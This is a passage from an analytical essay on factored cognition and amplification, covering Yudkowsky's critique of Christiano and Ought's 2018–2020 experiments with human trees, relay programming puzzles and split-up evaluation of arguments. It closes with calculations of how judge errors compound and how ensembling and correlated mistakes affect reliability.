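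A comment by Vaniver under Christiano's HCH post has the same problem. In it, Hugh wants to prove a conjecture, thinks he could do it with lemmas A, B and C, and asks for each of them. The copy of Hugh asked to prove A thinks he could do it with three smaller lemmas, and so on until the lemmas are easy. This convincingly describes how a proof splits up once someone has found it, but Vaniver has Hugh think of the right lemmas straight away. Knowing which lemmas would help is much of what a mathematician spends years learning.

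A large enough tree could do without such insight by trying every possible answer. For example, workers could write out every possible proof of up to a thousand characters and check each one. This requires an answer that workers can check step by step, as they can for a formal proof but usually can't for a transport plan. It also requires an unlimited HCH, because with fifty symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of exactly a thousand characters. In any tree that people could build, the workers have to find good ways to split the problem.

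### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano once gave cousin_it a guess at the size of tree that might manage something like the textbook problem. He said that ten levels of people, with a day and ten queries each, might get from no calculus to general relativity, but that this depended on the human and was hard to know. He didn't say whether he meant that the tree would discover the theory or learn it from books.

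The work in that tree adds up to about 3 million years, but how long it takes to finish depends heavily on whether workers ask their questions together or wait for one answer before asking the next. If each worker sends her questions in r batches, and her own day of thinking is spread around the waiting, a tree of k levels takes

T(k) = 1 + r × T(k − 1) days, with T(1) = 1

| How each worker sends her ten questions | Time for ten levels |
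|---|---|
| All at once | 10 days |
| In two batches | 1,023 days, or 2.8 years |
| In three batches | 29,524 days, or 81 years |
| One at a time | 1,111,111,111 days, or about 3 million years |

The ten-day version would need a billion people working on the lowest level on the same day. More fundamentally, no line of thought could last longer than ten days, because that is the longest chain of workers in which each depends on the one before. Every worker would also have to write all ten of her questions before seeing any answers. Someone learning calculus can hardly do that, because what puzzles her on the second day depends on what she understood on the first. Asking one question at a time solves this, but with people it would take 3 million years. Christiano and colleagues can count working in sequence as an advantage because they have fast models in mind.

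cousin_it was not persuaded, and replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. This was the right thing to ask, since a believable account of those days would amount to a method for splitting up the problem. Christiano didn't answer under the post.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar point in March 2018, in a long critique of Christiano's approach that included Christiano's replies. Much of the critique concerns whether a machine could imitate people faithfully and safely, but it also questions what trees of people could do. Yudkowsky described people who work for one day each, know only arithmetic when they start, and are clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number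 of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He picked it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone who doesn't understand calculus to use it.

The workers could succeed, in Yudkowsky's view, only by carrying out the steps of a much more intelligent program without understanding it. He compared them in that case to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Affable shows that people can work this way, because a person who answers its questions about variables doesn't need to know what the program is for. But the workers' good intentions wouldn't help then, because they couldn't steer the program away from harm without knowing what it was doing. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers,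 none of whom sees the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. He recalled that Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the process would keep improving. He imagined a Go program that chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Engineers could train a second program to copy the first one's state after a long run, and start again from there. But without an outside measure of who wins, the result could never get past the first program's ceiling. He argued that amplification similarly can only bring out what people would be capable of in the limit. He could believe in a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, but wasn't sure that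 people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected even people with little time each to converge eventually on good enough answers. On safety, he thought harm came from particular optimisation pressures, and he hoped to combine weak agents in a way that made them more capable without introducing those pressures. He said he wasn't assuming that a system made of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He conceded that even well-meaning workers could end up carrying out a harmful optimisation, in which case amplification would have failed.

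Yudkowsky's challenge is a strong reason for doubt, but not a proof. He couldn't see how such a system would invent the technique, but the workers might find a way he hadn't thought of, perhaps by writing explanations for one another that each make one more step understandable. Christiano's reply isn't conclusive either, because he gave no example of people converging in this way on something that none of them had time to learn. The theoretical results don't settle the disagreement, because they take the method as given.

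Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, described the dispute as one about how far cognitive work can be split up. He suggested that he and Yudkowsky find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them. He thought the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment, but he wanted more precise predictions first. As of July 2018, Ought had done only informal tests in which one person worked through a whole tree alone. That person knew the larger problem at every step, so the tests could not show how people would manage without that knowledge. Ought planned to test this with about five participants within two months.

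## Ought's first experiments in 2018: reading questions and programming puzzles

Ought tested isolated workers a little later than it had planned. From September to November 2018, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles in a chain that Ought named Relay. In about the last two months of the year, small groups organized as a tree answered reading questions in Mosaic, Ought's web app for asking and answering subquestions. Ought (2018) reported in December that the two experiments had taken about 100 hours of participants' time, split evenly between them.

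Both experiments used factored generation, in which workers split up the job of producing an answer. Ought described the work as exploratory. It was still learning how to run such experiments and did not expect them to give substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. They do show how workers spend their time when they have to hand over a problem every few minutes.

### Reading a passage in ninety-second pieces

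Ought held seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, about one a week, with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Every session except the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

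SAT passages at the time were 500 to 750 words long, which an average adult takes two or three minutes to read. A worker with 90 seconds couldn't finish the passage, let alone think about the question. The top worker could give each worker a pointer to a different paragraph, but as with the car crash in the novel, the explanation might be somewhere nobody thinks to look.

With ten people and dozens of workspaces, Ought needed a way to assign the work. In July, Ought (2018) had suggested that a human manager could do this. It turned out to be harder for the manager than expected, so the web developer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

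In Mosaic, each workspace had a time budget that ran down while someone worked there. Participants never settled whether a worker should use all of her time or give back what she couldn't use well. The choice is hard because she can't see whether another branch of the tree is short of time. Ought found that shared rules on such matters were important and collected proposals for them, but by December people were not following them consistently.

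In early internal trials, Ought asked people to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It later let participants do whatever the software allowed. It also decided it wanted a mostly stable group that could get better at splitting questions. Such practice is compatible with factored cognition, since a worker can be an expert at splitting questions while knowing nothing about the problem. But the participants practised on one type of question and discussed their strategies in a shared chat. If they had become reliable at SAT questions, part of their method would have come from those conversations, much as CrowdForge's method came from its designers, rather than from workers who each saw only a fragment.

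### An hour or more for a ten-minute question

The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributes this to the one-hour sessions and thinks the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. Reading questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours. The tree took at least twelve times as long if the same questions were quickest and slowest in both cases. Other pairings of the figures give minimum ratios of 6 (one hour against ten minutes) and 24 (two hours against five minutes).

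Ought does not make clear whether it means hours on the clock or hours of work added up over all the participants. If four people were busy on a question throughout, twelve times as long on the clock would mean 48 times as much work. The second session doesn't settle which it means, because many questions would have remained unfinished even if Ought was adding up everyone's time. Its seven to ten participants attempted five questions, so each question received at most 1.4 to 2 hours of work.

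Some of this overhead would remain without isolation, because writing out every step takes time even when one person works through a whole tree alone. Mosaic also could not yet reuse earlier steps automatically, so people repeated routine ones by hand. The five to ten minutes are for a person who simply reads the passage and answers, so the ratio combines the time spent spelling everything out with the time added by isolation. To measure the effect of isolation alone, as Ought had hoped to in July, someone would have to time one person doing the entire breakdown.

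Needing twelve times as much work would not refute the theory, given the hopes for distillation. A more important question is whether this overhead keeps growing as problems get harder, and questions that all take about ten minutes can't show that. They can't show superhuman performance either, because an educated person with enough time will usually get an SAT question right. In the second comparison, against one member with ample time, the tree could therefore at best match that person.

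Ought was hesitant to draw conclusions, but judged factored cognition so far "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to solve the reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but thought it likely that the experiments had not yet reached the core difficulty. The participants were also unusually well suited to the work. Stuhlmüller later confirmed that they already knew what amplification was and what it was for. They probably wrote better self-contained questions than newcomers would, because they understood why the next worker would lack their context. Ought planned to move on to longer experiments with paid contractors.

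### Limits on text, and oracles

The 90-second limit forced people to work in small pieces, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the questions harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about bandwidth limits such as its 400-character cap. A worker who can read only about seventy words still can't see the whole passage, but she has time to think about those words and phrase her subquestions properly. Slow typing and an unfamiliar screen also matter less.

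Limiting text instead of time moves the experiments somewhat away from the original question, which concerns people with little time. With only a text limit, a worker could spend an afternoon on her seventy words. The extra time would help her little on a reading question, but on a mathematical question she could do a lot of reasoning in her head, leaving no record of it for a model to learn from. A success with limited text would therefore be weaker evidence unless the experimenters also reported how long people took.

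To deal with the shortage of time, Ought used oracles, participants who had unlimited time and full background information. Oracles answered the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about whether splitting works, and left the more interesting ones to the other workers. For example, an oracle could answer a question about what a word in the passage meant, because the experimenters would learn little from watching several people split that question further.

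We learn more from failures than from successes when a tree uses oracles. If the workers fail even though the oracles gave them good answers, the likely cause is how they split the question or combined the answers. If they succeed, we still have to assume that ordinary workers could have answered the questions the oracles answered, which is a small version of the hypothesis under test. An oracle also knows the larger problem, so she may unintentionally tell a worker what he needs to know instead of answering the question he asked.

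### Ten-minute turns at programming

Relay had begun as an idea for a game. Buck Shlegeris, who later co-authored the paper on amplifying weak experts, proposed it on his blog (bshlgrs, 2017) after reading Christiano's writing on amplification. The first player receives an email with a hard programming problem and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. The game continues with fresh players until somebody solves the problem. His example asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. He didn't think he would get far with it in ten minutes, but was 75 per cent confident that he could solve it in five hours.

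Shlegeris imagined the email opening with a stack of tasks. The first player might list three possible approaches. Later players would each investigate one and write a summary, and another would read the summaries and pursue whichever approach looked best. He was unsure how much the ten-minute turns would slow people down, and expected this to depend on the task. He thought building the visible part of a web app would take less than twice as long, because the order of steps is so obvious. He doubted that copies of himself could ever turn a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns without translation tools, though he admitted that this would take him a long time in any case. Translation is difficult here for the same reason as Christiano's relativity textbook, which is that somebody has to learn something first.

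Ben Goldhaber built and ran the version Ought tested. Players shared a Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The first player saw only the problem, and after ten minutes the next took over the notes and the code. Players didn't have to ask subquestions, because Ought wanted to see which strategies they would develop by themselves. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The site checks answers automatically. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers thought a player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for the puzzles they used.

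In December 2018, Ought reported that 98 users had made 281 attempts on 40 problems, over about 47 hours in total, and had solved four. In 2020 the organisers reported 103 programmers, 48 hours and four solutions, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

Solving only four of the forty problems was not a clear failure, because the players spent little time on each. The average problem received seven turns, or seventy minutes, and one person working alone might have needed at least that long. Fifteen problems received fewer than five turns. To solve most of the forty, a relay would have had to be nearly as efficient as a single programmer, which nobody expected.

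Near misses also counted as failures. Thirteen attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was wrong by 0.00000001, and seven people made significant progress on another puzzle, Empty Chairs, without finishing it. But on Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and reached the right answer over three attempts. The task in that puzzle is to count the possible thirty-day attendance records for a child who is late at most once and never absent three days in a row. A program can build up the total day by day by tracking whether the child has been late and how many consecutive absences the record ends with. One player can explain this method to the next in two sentences, which may be why the handovers went well.

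Most players also had little practice. Ought noticed that people tended to need several attempts to get a feel for Relay, but the average user made fewer than three. Practice mattered because a group does well when each player makes a small contribution that leaves the next player in a better position, instead of trying to get as far as possible alone. Skill also varied widely, and some players could not have solved these puzzles even alone and with plenty of time. Ought acknowledged that this makes it hard to say whether splitting up the work caused a given failure.

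Ought didn't run a controlled comparison with single programmers, so we can't tell from Relay how much the ten-minute turns slowed people down. The organisers' figure of 20 to 90 minutes gives only a rough idea of what one person could have done. Ought could have given half of the puzzles to single programmers of similar ability, with the same total time, and then swapped the puzzles between the two groups.

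### The cost of catching up

One player later recalled finding ten pages of notes that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, this player spent the full ten minutes just reading the problem and the notes.

A simple formula illustrates how much this can cost, though nobody measured the quantities in it. If catching up takes r of a player's ten minutes, n turns yield

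n(10 − r)

useful minutes. Suppose a puzzle needs an hour of useful work. If catching up takes two minutes, eight players are enough. If it takes eight minutes, the puzzle needs thirty players and five hours. If it takes ten, no number of players will ever solve it.

Notes also tend to get longer. Suppose the first player has nothing to read, and each later player needs one more minute of reading than the player before. The first ten players then contribute 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 useful minutes, and the eleventh only reads. Such a chain can't finish a puzzle that needs an hour of work, however many people join it.

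Catching up for eight minutes uses 80 per cent of a ten-minute turn but only 13 per cent of an hour-long one. Shlegeris had expected turn length to matter, guessing that the game would be impossible with ten seconds each and quite a bit easier with two weeks each. A poor result with ten-minute turns is therefore weak evidence about Christiano's workers, some of whom have a whole day.

Players can also spend time shortening the notes. If four players with ten minutes each need eight minutes to catch up, they do eight minutes of useful work in total. If one of them spends her whole turn tidying, and this cuts the reading time to three minutes, the other three do 21 minutes of useful work. On at least one puzzle, players wrote down a plan to reserve some turns for organising the notes. On another, several players cleaned up a messy document and made a list of next steps from it. However, whoever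 tidies has only ten minutes to understand what matters and decide what to leave out.

### A bug that outlasted 41 players

The longest chain had 41 players, who had nearly seven hours in total. Their puzzle, Pandigital Step Numbers, asks how many numbers below 10⁴⁰ contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighbouring digits that always differ by one. They made substantial progress, but their program still had one faulty line when the last player finished. The program recorded which digits a number had used so far, and the faulty line marked the number's first digit as unused.

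In the smallest case, only one ten-digit number meets the conditions, 9876543210. A program that fails to record the first digit will miss the 9 and report that there are no such numbers. A player who compared that result with the correct count of one could have noticed the error within a few minutes. Finding the faulty line might have taken longer, because the program was large and the problem complex.

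Players in a relay, unlike those in a simple tree, can repair earlier mistakes. This didn't help these 41 people, probably because nobody had enough time both to understand the program and to search it for mistakes. Ought observed that players working with strangers can't easily be confident that nobody has introduced a bug earlier, and sometimes somebody had. A programmer working alone remembers which lines she was unsure about, but a relay player has to either use up her turn checking everything or trust the code and risk building on an error.

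A tree could in theory handle the checking better, by showing one worker only a particular function and asking whether it records the digits correctly. That question is self-contained and fits easily into ten minutes. But someone must think to ask it, and must describe what the function should do accurately enough for a stranger to notice a mistake.

### Tactics that seemed to help

Ought found that it helped to test each part of a solution and to spend some of the turn preparing for the next player, for instance by restating the problem in simpler terms. Players also kept lists of tasks and marked which were ready to do and which somebody first had to make more concrete. In the early rounds, they had begun, without instructions, to tag their notes with square brackets and cross things out so that later players could quickly see what to skip.

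The player who had lost whole turns to reading made the most progress when the notes included a clear next step. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and this player could write it within ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The test was a self-contained subtask, so in this player's experience the relay worked best when it resembled a tree. This is mildly encouraging for factored cognition, but an earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed such a test. Testing for primes is also a standard exercise that many programmers have met before, so the player didn't have to learn an unfamiliar idea in ten minutes.

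Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising. It started running Relay with regular teams, to reduce the problems with strangers and inexperience, but later stopped work on it. For Mosaic, it planned to try a wider range of questions, gradually add participants, and split tasks more finely, in ways that would look more like algorithms. By October 2019, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), its experiments had moved from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of answers.

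## Ought's experiments on judging answers, 2019 to January 2020

In March 2019, Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation, in which workers split up the job of judging other people's answers. If the task is to list the nouns in a sentence, a worker in factored generation writes the list, while a worker in factored evaluation sees two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one.

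Ought gave four reasons for the change. Experts and some machine learning systems can already produce good answers to many questions, so there is little point in rebuilding those answers out of small pieces if a tree can check them. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one. For example, a person can check a finished Sudoku much faster than she could solve it.

Experience with factored generation had also been discouraging, because splitting up any task of interesting complexity took an extremely large tree. Ought could keep a tree small by letting oracles, the participants with full information, answer for whole branches, and by examining only the hardest branches. An adversary who wins by pointing to a question on which splitting fails could find those branches. But an experiment with oracles and an adversary is close to factored evaluation.

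The remaining reason concerned training. A model that imitates workers imperfectly will sometimes do things that none of them did, and records of good work don't show how bad those things are. Engineers would have to add a measure of how far the model's behaviour is from the workers'. Judgements about which of two answers is better avoid this problem because engineers can use them directly as a reward.

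The change also made the experiments a less direct test of whether a tree can outperform any one person. In factored generation, the workers have to do all the thinking behind the answer, whereas in factored evaluation an expert with years of training can do most of it and the workers only have to recognise that she is right. Checking an answer is much easier than producing one for a Sudoku, but perhaps not for a choice between two city transport plans, where most of the problem is telling which plan is better.

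### A judge who cannot read the review

For much of 2019, participants played a game based on album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The main question was what the reviewer thought of the album. A judge had to decide, but could read at most 650 characters, or a little over a hundred words. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer.

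The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, with one again trying to deceive, and a new judge decided which answer to accept. The new judge worked under the same rules and could ask her own questions, which went to further judges. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything. Nobody was allowed to lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from in it, so quotations were the only thing judges could trust.

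In the question period after his June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller said Ought told the honest expert to read the text and be as accurate as possible. The malicious expert won if the judge chose an answer that was clearly wrong to anyone who had read the whole text. Ought rewarded the malicious expert for winning but did not yet reward the honest one, and relied on participants to do the right thing.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of the talk, describes a similar game about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The first judge has to decide whether the plan could have worked. She hears that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material, and asks how strong this argument is. A second judge sees only that question and two answers to it, one calling the argument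 strong and the other saying that some claims refute it. He asks whether the programme's makers doubted that the material would work for anything bigger.

A third judge receives two quotations from the Wikipedia article, one about the material being bulletproof and one about the makers building a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The third judge can pick the second quotation without knowing anything about the war. The second judge then has reason to reject the argument, and the first judge has reason to doubt the plan.

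### Two months on one question

By October 2019, more than sixty people were together spending over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments, compared with about 100 hours in total for the two experiments of 2018. That month, Ought reported that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably on these texts.

One difficulty was that the trees were still too large. In what Ought called an extreme example, a tree ran for more than two months without reaching an answer to its main question. By then it contained 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had completed 195 assignments, between four and five per subquestion. The main question was what a reviewer thought, which one person could find out by reading the review. Even a shallow tree can reach this size. If the first judge asks six questions and each of the six judges below her does the same, the tree has 42 subquestions, and one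 more full level would add 216.

Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. In a tree with three full levels, this reduces the number of judges from 43 to three. However, the result depends more on the honest expert, because she has to know where the malicious expert's case is weakest.

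Ought had also hoped that participants who got feedback and wanted to win would find good strategies by themselves. One participant, Erol Can Akbaba, proposed splitting each answer into separate claims and asking for evidence on each. Liam Donovan proposed asking the experts for probabilities and for the parts of each answer most likely to mislead. Christiano and Ought's William Saunders suggested always asking the experts which procedure to use and then following it. Saunders also suggested having the experts write out their whole argument in a standard form before anyone judged it.

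Ought thought none of these was enough by itself, and many of the strategies people tried were too closely fitted to the rules of the game. It concluded that strategies needed sustained attention from a few people, and that a background in probability and logic helped. Its staff would now design the strategies and participants would carry them out, starting with single-layer trees.

These experiments bear on the objection that workers in short sessions can carry out a method but can't invent one. Ought's participants had months of practice and didn't find a reliable method even for album reviews. However, they worked on strategy only occasionally, and Ought's staff also found it hard, so the failure doesn't show that a tree could never find one. It did lead Ought to return to the usual arrangement in crowd work, where an outsider divides up the task.

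The game also showed that one careless mistake can let the malicious expert win undeservedly, and even skilled judges sometimes misread a question. Ought began to look at ensembling, in which several people do the same subtask and a vote decides which answer to use.

### Forty-nine arguments about films

Ensembling was central to Ought's next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published in January 2020. The study used only people, as did almost all of Ought's experiments apart from some small tests with the language model GPT-2.

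An expert first read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The same expert then built an argument for the claim, called a claim tree, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations from the review that undermined the argument.

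Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert put subclaims between the claim and the quotations, which split the argument into several steps. One judge might see a single subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see all the subclaims, assume they were true, and estimate how likely the main claim was. No judge was supposed to know the other steps, whereas in Irving and colleagues' debate method, the judge usually sees the whole exchange.

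At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. If four judges give a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, so the step fails if the threshold is 50 per cent. Ought counted the whole claim as false if any step failed.

Ought built 51 trees and analyzed 49, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, about four each, and an average of 7.5 people judged each step. Ought again limited judges by text, to about 400 to 600 characters per step, and not by time. Because the experts' opinions defined which claims were true, a tree could at best match someone who had read a one-page review.

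In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for accuracy, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples.

| Depth | Percentile, threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Interval |
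|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.41–0.68 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.76 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.80 |

### How much the settings contributed

Accuracy rises with depth, as factored cognition would predict. But Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. It cared most about not accepting false claims, so it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. It had picked a threshold in advance based on earlier work, but the set-up had changed too much for that threshold to be useful.

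Such fitting gave even the depth-0 judges, who saw no evidence, an accuracy of 0.55. Their median estimate had been 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right on only 20 of 51 claims.

An even simpler baseline is to call every claim false, which gives an accuracy of 0.51. Compared with this baseline, judges gain one correct verdict for each true claim they accept and lose one for each false claim they accept. The depth-0 judges gained two correct verdicts overall, the depth-1 judges seven, and the depth-2 judges nine. Evidence and splitting together therefore produced about seven more correct verdicts per fifty claims than guesswork with well-chosen settings.

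Depth 2 is 14 percentage points ahead of depth 0, but the samples are small and the margin of error is about 19 points either way. It is five points ahead of depth 1, with a margin of about 18. These margins treat the depths as separate samples, and comparing verdicts claim by claim would probably narrow them. Ought says that its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly. A gain from depth 1 to depth 2 would have supported splitting the argument further.

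The intervals also don't account for the choice of settings, so they understate the uncertainty. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, the depth-2 judges' accuracy falls to 0.59 and their precision to 0.60. The interval for accuracy is then 0.45 to 0.72, which includes the 0.51 accuracy of calling everything false. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75 per cent, their accuracy is 0.55, the same as for the judges who saw no evidence.

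The published counts also contain small inconsistencies. Ought says it limited the analysis to 49 trees, but the counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. The two extra trees, one true and one false, could change accuracy at those depths by only about two points. At the 25th percentile, the published precision and recall imply eight accepted false claims, but Ought's discussion lists nine, which would lower accuracy from 0.59 to 0.57.

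The best setting at depth 2 also combines opinions in a strange way. With seven or eight judges, the 1st percentile is almost the lowest estimate anyone gave, so a single judge who put a step below about 23 per cent could reject the whole claim. An average tree received about 32 judgments, and a true claim had to get through nearly all of them without a veto. This helps explain why the judges accepted only ten of the 24 true claims. It also means that a step was harder to pass if more people judged it, and Ought did not control how many did.

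Still, the fitting doesn't explain everything. If Ought had fixed the depth-2 setting in advance, a split as uneven as ten true claims to one false would arise by chance only about once in 500 experiments. The pattern is similar at the 25th percentile, where nine trees with false claims had a step that scored below 25 per cent, compared with one tree with a true claim. Judges who saw one step at a time apparently noticed some bad arguments, although by that test they would have missed the other sixteen.

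Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, described the method as brittle even for arguments of one to five steps, even though the conditions were fairly favourable. The same Ought employee wrote both the claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The claims also stayed close to the text. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree, though Ought tried to schedule around this and excluded those who said it had affected them. But judges disagreed so much that Ought suspected its instructions were unclear, and better instructions might have improved the results without changing how the work was split.

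### A false claim that looked true

Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile. One false claim that judges accepted was, in simplified form, that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer used "kids" and "brats", which sound like teenagers, to describe people in their twenties who behaved childishly, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate.

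For claims like this, Ought estimated that a reader who sees only the quotations should give the claim a probability above 60 per cent, while a reader of the whole review should give it less than 10 per cent. The odds have to fall from at least 3:2 to at most 1:9, so the missing context has to be at least 13.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The second expert had to supply this context in about 200 characters of direct quotation from a review that might run to 5,000, and the relevant remarks were scattered.

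The judges in this case drew a reasonable conclusion from what they saw, but the question depended on context that nobody had managed to write into it. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims as well as give quotations, so that she could say the activists were adults and support this with her own evidence. It had not tested this change.

Another false claim that judges accepted was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But it was the film's artistic treatment of history that excited him. A judge could have noticed the gap without more context, by comparing the claim with the subclaims. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because nobody can quote something the reviewer never wrote. Judges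 overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

Judges also rejected twelve true claims. In eight of these cases, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially, so we can learn little from them about splitting. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, which is more of a problem for the method. For example, a critic can spend a paragraph describing a long-suffering heroine so sympathetically that readers know he likes the film, though he never states it in any one sentence. Such a paragraph loses much of its force when cut into short quotations.

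### Twenty steps in a row

The film arguments had about four steps, but arguments for anything difficult would have many more. If a judge passes each sound step with probability 0.9, and her mistakes on different steps are independent, a sound argument of twenty steps survives with probability

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

So she would reject 88 per cent of correct twenty-step arguments, even though she judges nine steps in ten correctly. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical analysis of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, states generally that a chain which needs every stage to be right can only become less reliable as it grows.

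Ought's own results suggest an even lower figure. At the best depth-2 setting, judges accepted 42 per cent of true claims over an average of 4.2 steps, or about 0.81 per step. At that rate, they would accept a true twenty-step argument only about 1.5 per cent of the time. This is a rough extrapolation, because some of the rejected trees contained real mistakes and longer arguments might have easier steps.

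Splitting a step is meant to make judging easier, but it helps only if the smaller steps are much easier to judge. If judges pass a sound step 80 per cent of the time and someone splits it into four, the judges must pass each smaller step more than 94.6 per cent of the time to do better, since 0.946⁴ is about 0.80. Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would reliably settle more claims than one of depth 2, but this would happen only if judges' reliability on each step rose fast enough to offset the growing number of steps.

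Rejecting most sound arguments may be acceptable if the few that pass can be trusted. Suppose a false argument has one unsound step among its twenty, and the judge passes nine in ten sound steps and one in ten unsound ones. The false argument passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 1.4 per cent, so a sound argument is nine times as likely to pass. Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by this kind of ratio. In the film study, the fitted depth-2 setting multiplied the odds by about ten. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 per cent multiplied them by only 1.6, which gives very little protection against a persuasive false argument.

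Ensembling can recover most of the sound arguments that a single judge would reject. *When the crowd gets it wrong* gives the formula, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If N judges are each right with probability q, independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than N/2, of

C(N, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. For five judges who are each right nine times in ten, this gives

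10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

If five people judge each step and the majority decides, a sound argument of twenty steps passes every step with probability 0.991²⁰, or about 84 per cent. This takes 100 judgments instead of twenty. Eleven judges per step would raise the probability to 99 per cent. On these assumptions, human error increases the number of judgments needed but doesn't limit how long an argument can be.

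### When judges make the same mistake

The result of this calculation depends mainly on the assumption that judges err independently. Suppose each judge is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but half of those errors come from steps that mislead everyone, such as a quotation with an obvious but wrong reading. Then one step in twenty misleads every judge, however large the panel is. The table shows how often a sound twenty-step argument survives.

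| Judges per step | All mistakes independent | Half of mistakes shared by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 57% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 35% |
| 11 | 99% | 36% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36% |

When judges share mistakes, going from one judge to five still nearly triples the survival rate, but adding more has almost no effect. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* makes a similar point about numerical estimates, that large crowds gain a great deal from pooling independent judgements but very little from pooling heavily correlated ones.

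Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the size of the problem on a task very like Ought's, deciding whether one short text supports another. The calculation uses a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On one set of texts, nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. Human judges did better. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the texts. By the same formula, five such people are worth between three and four.

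Even this is probably too favourable to people. The correct answer in these datasets was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a misreading shared by most people counted as correct. Shared misreadings are also the mistakes that would most damage a tree of human judges.

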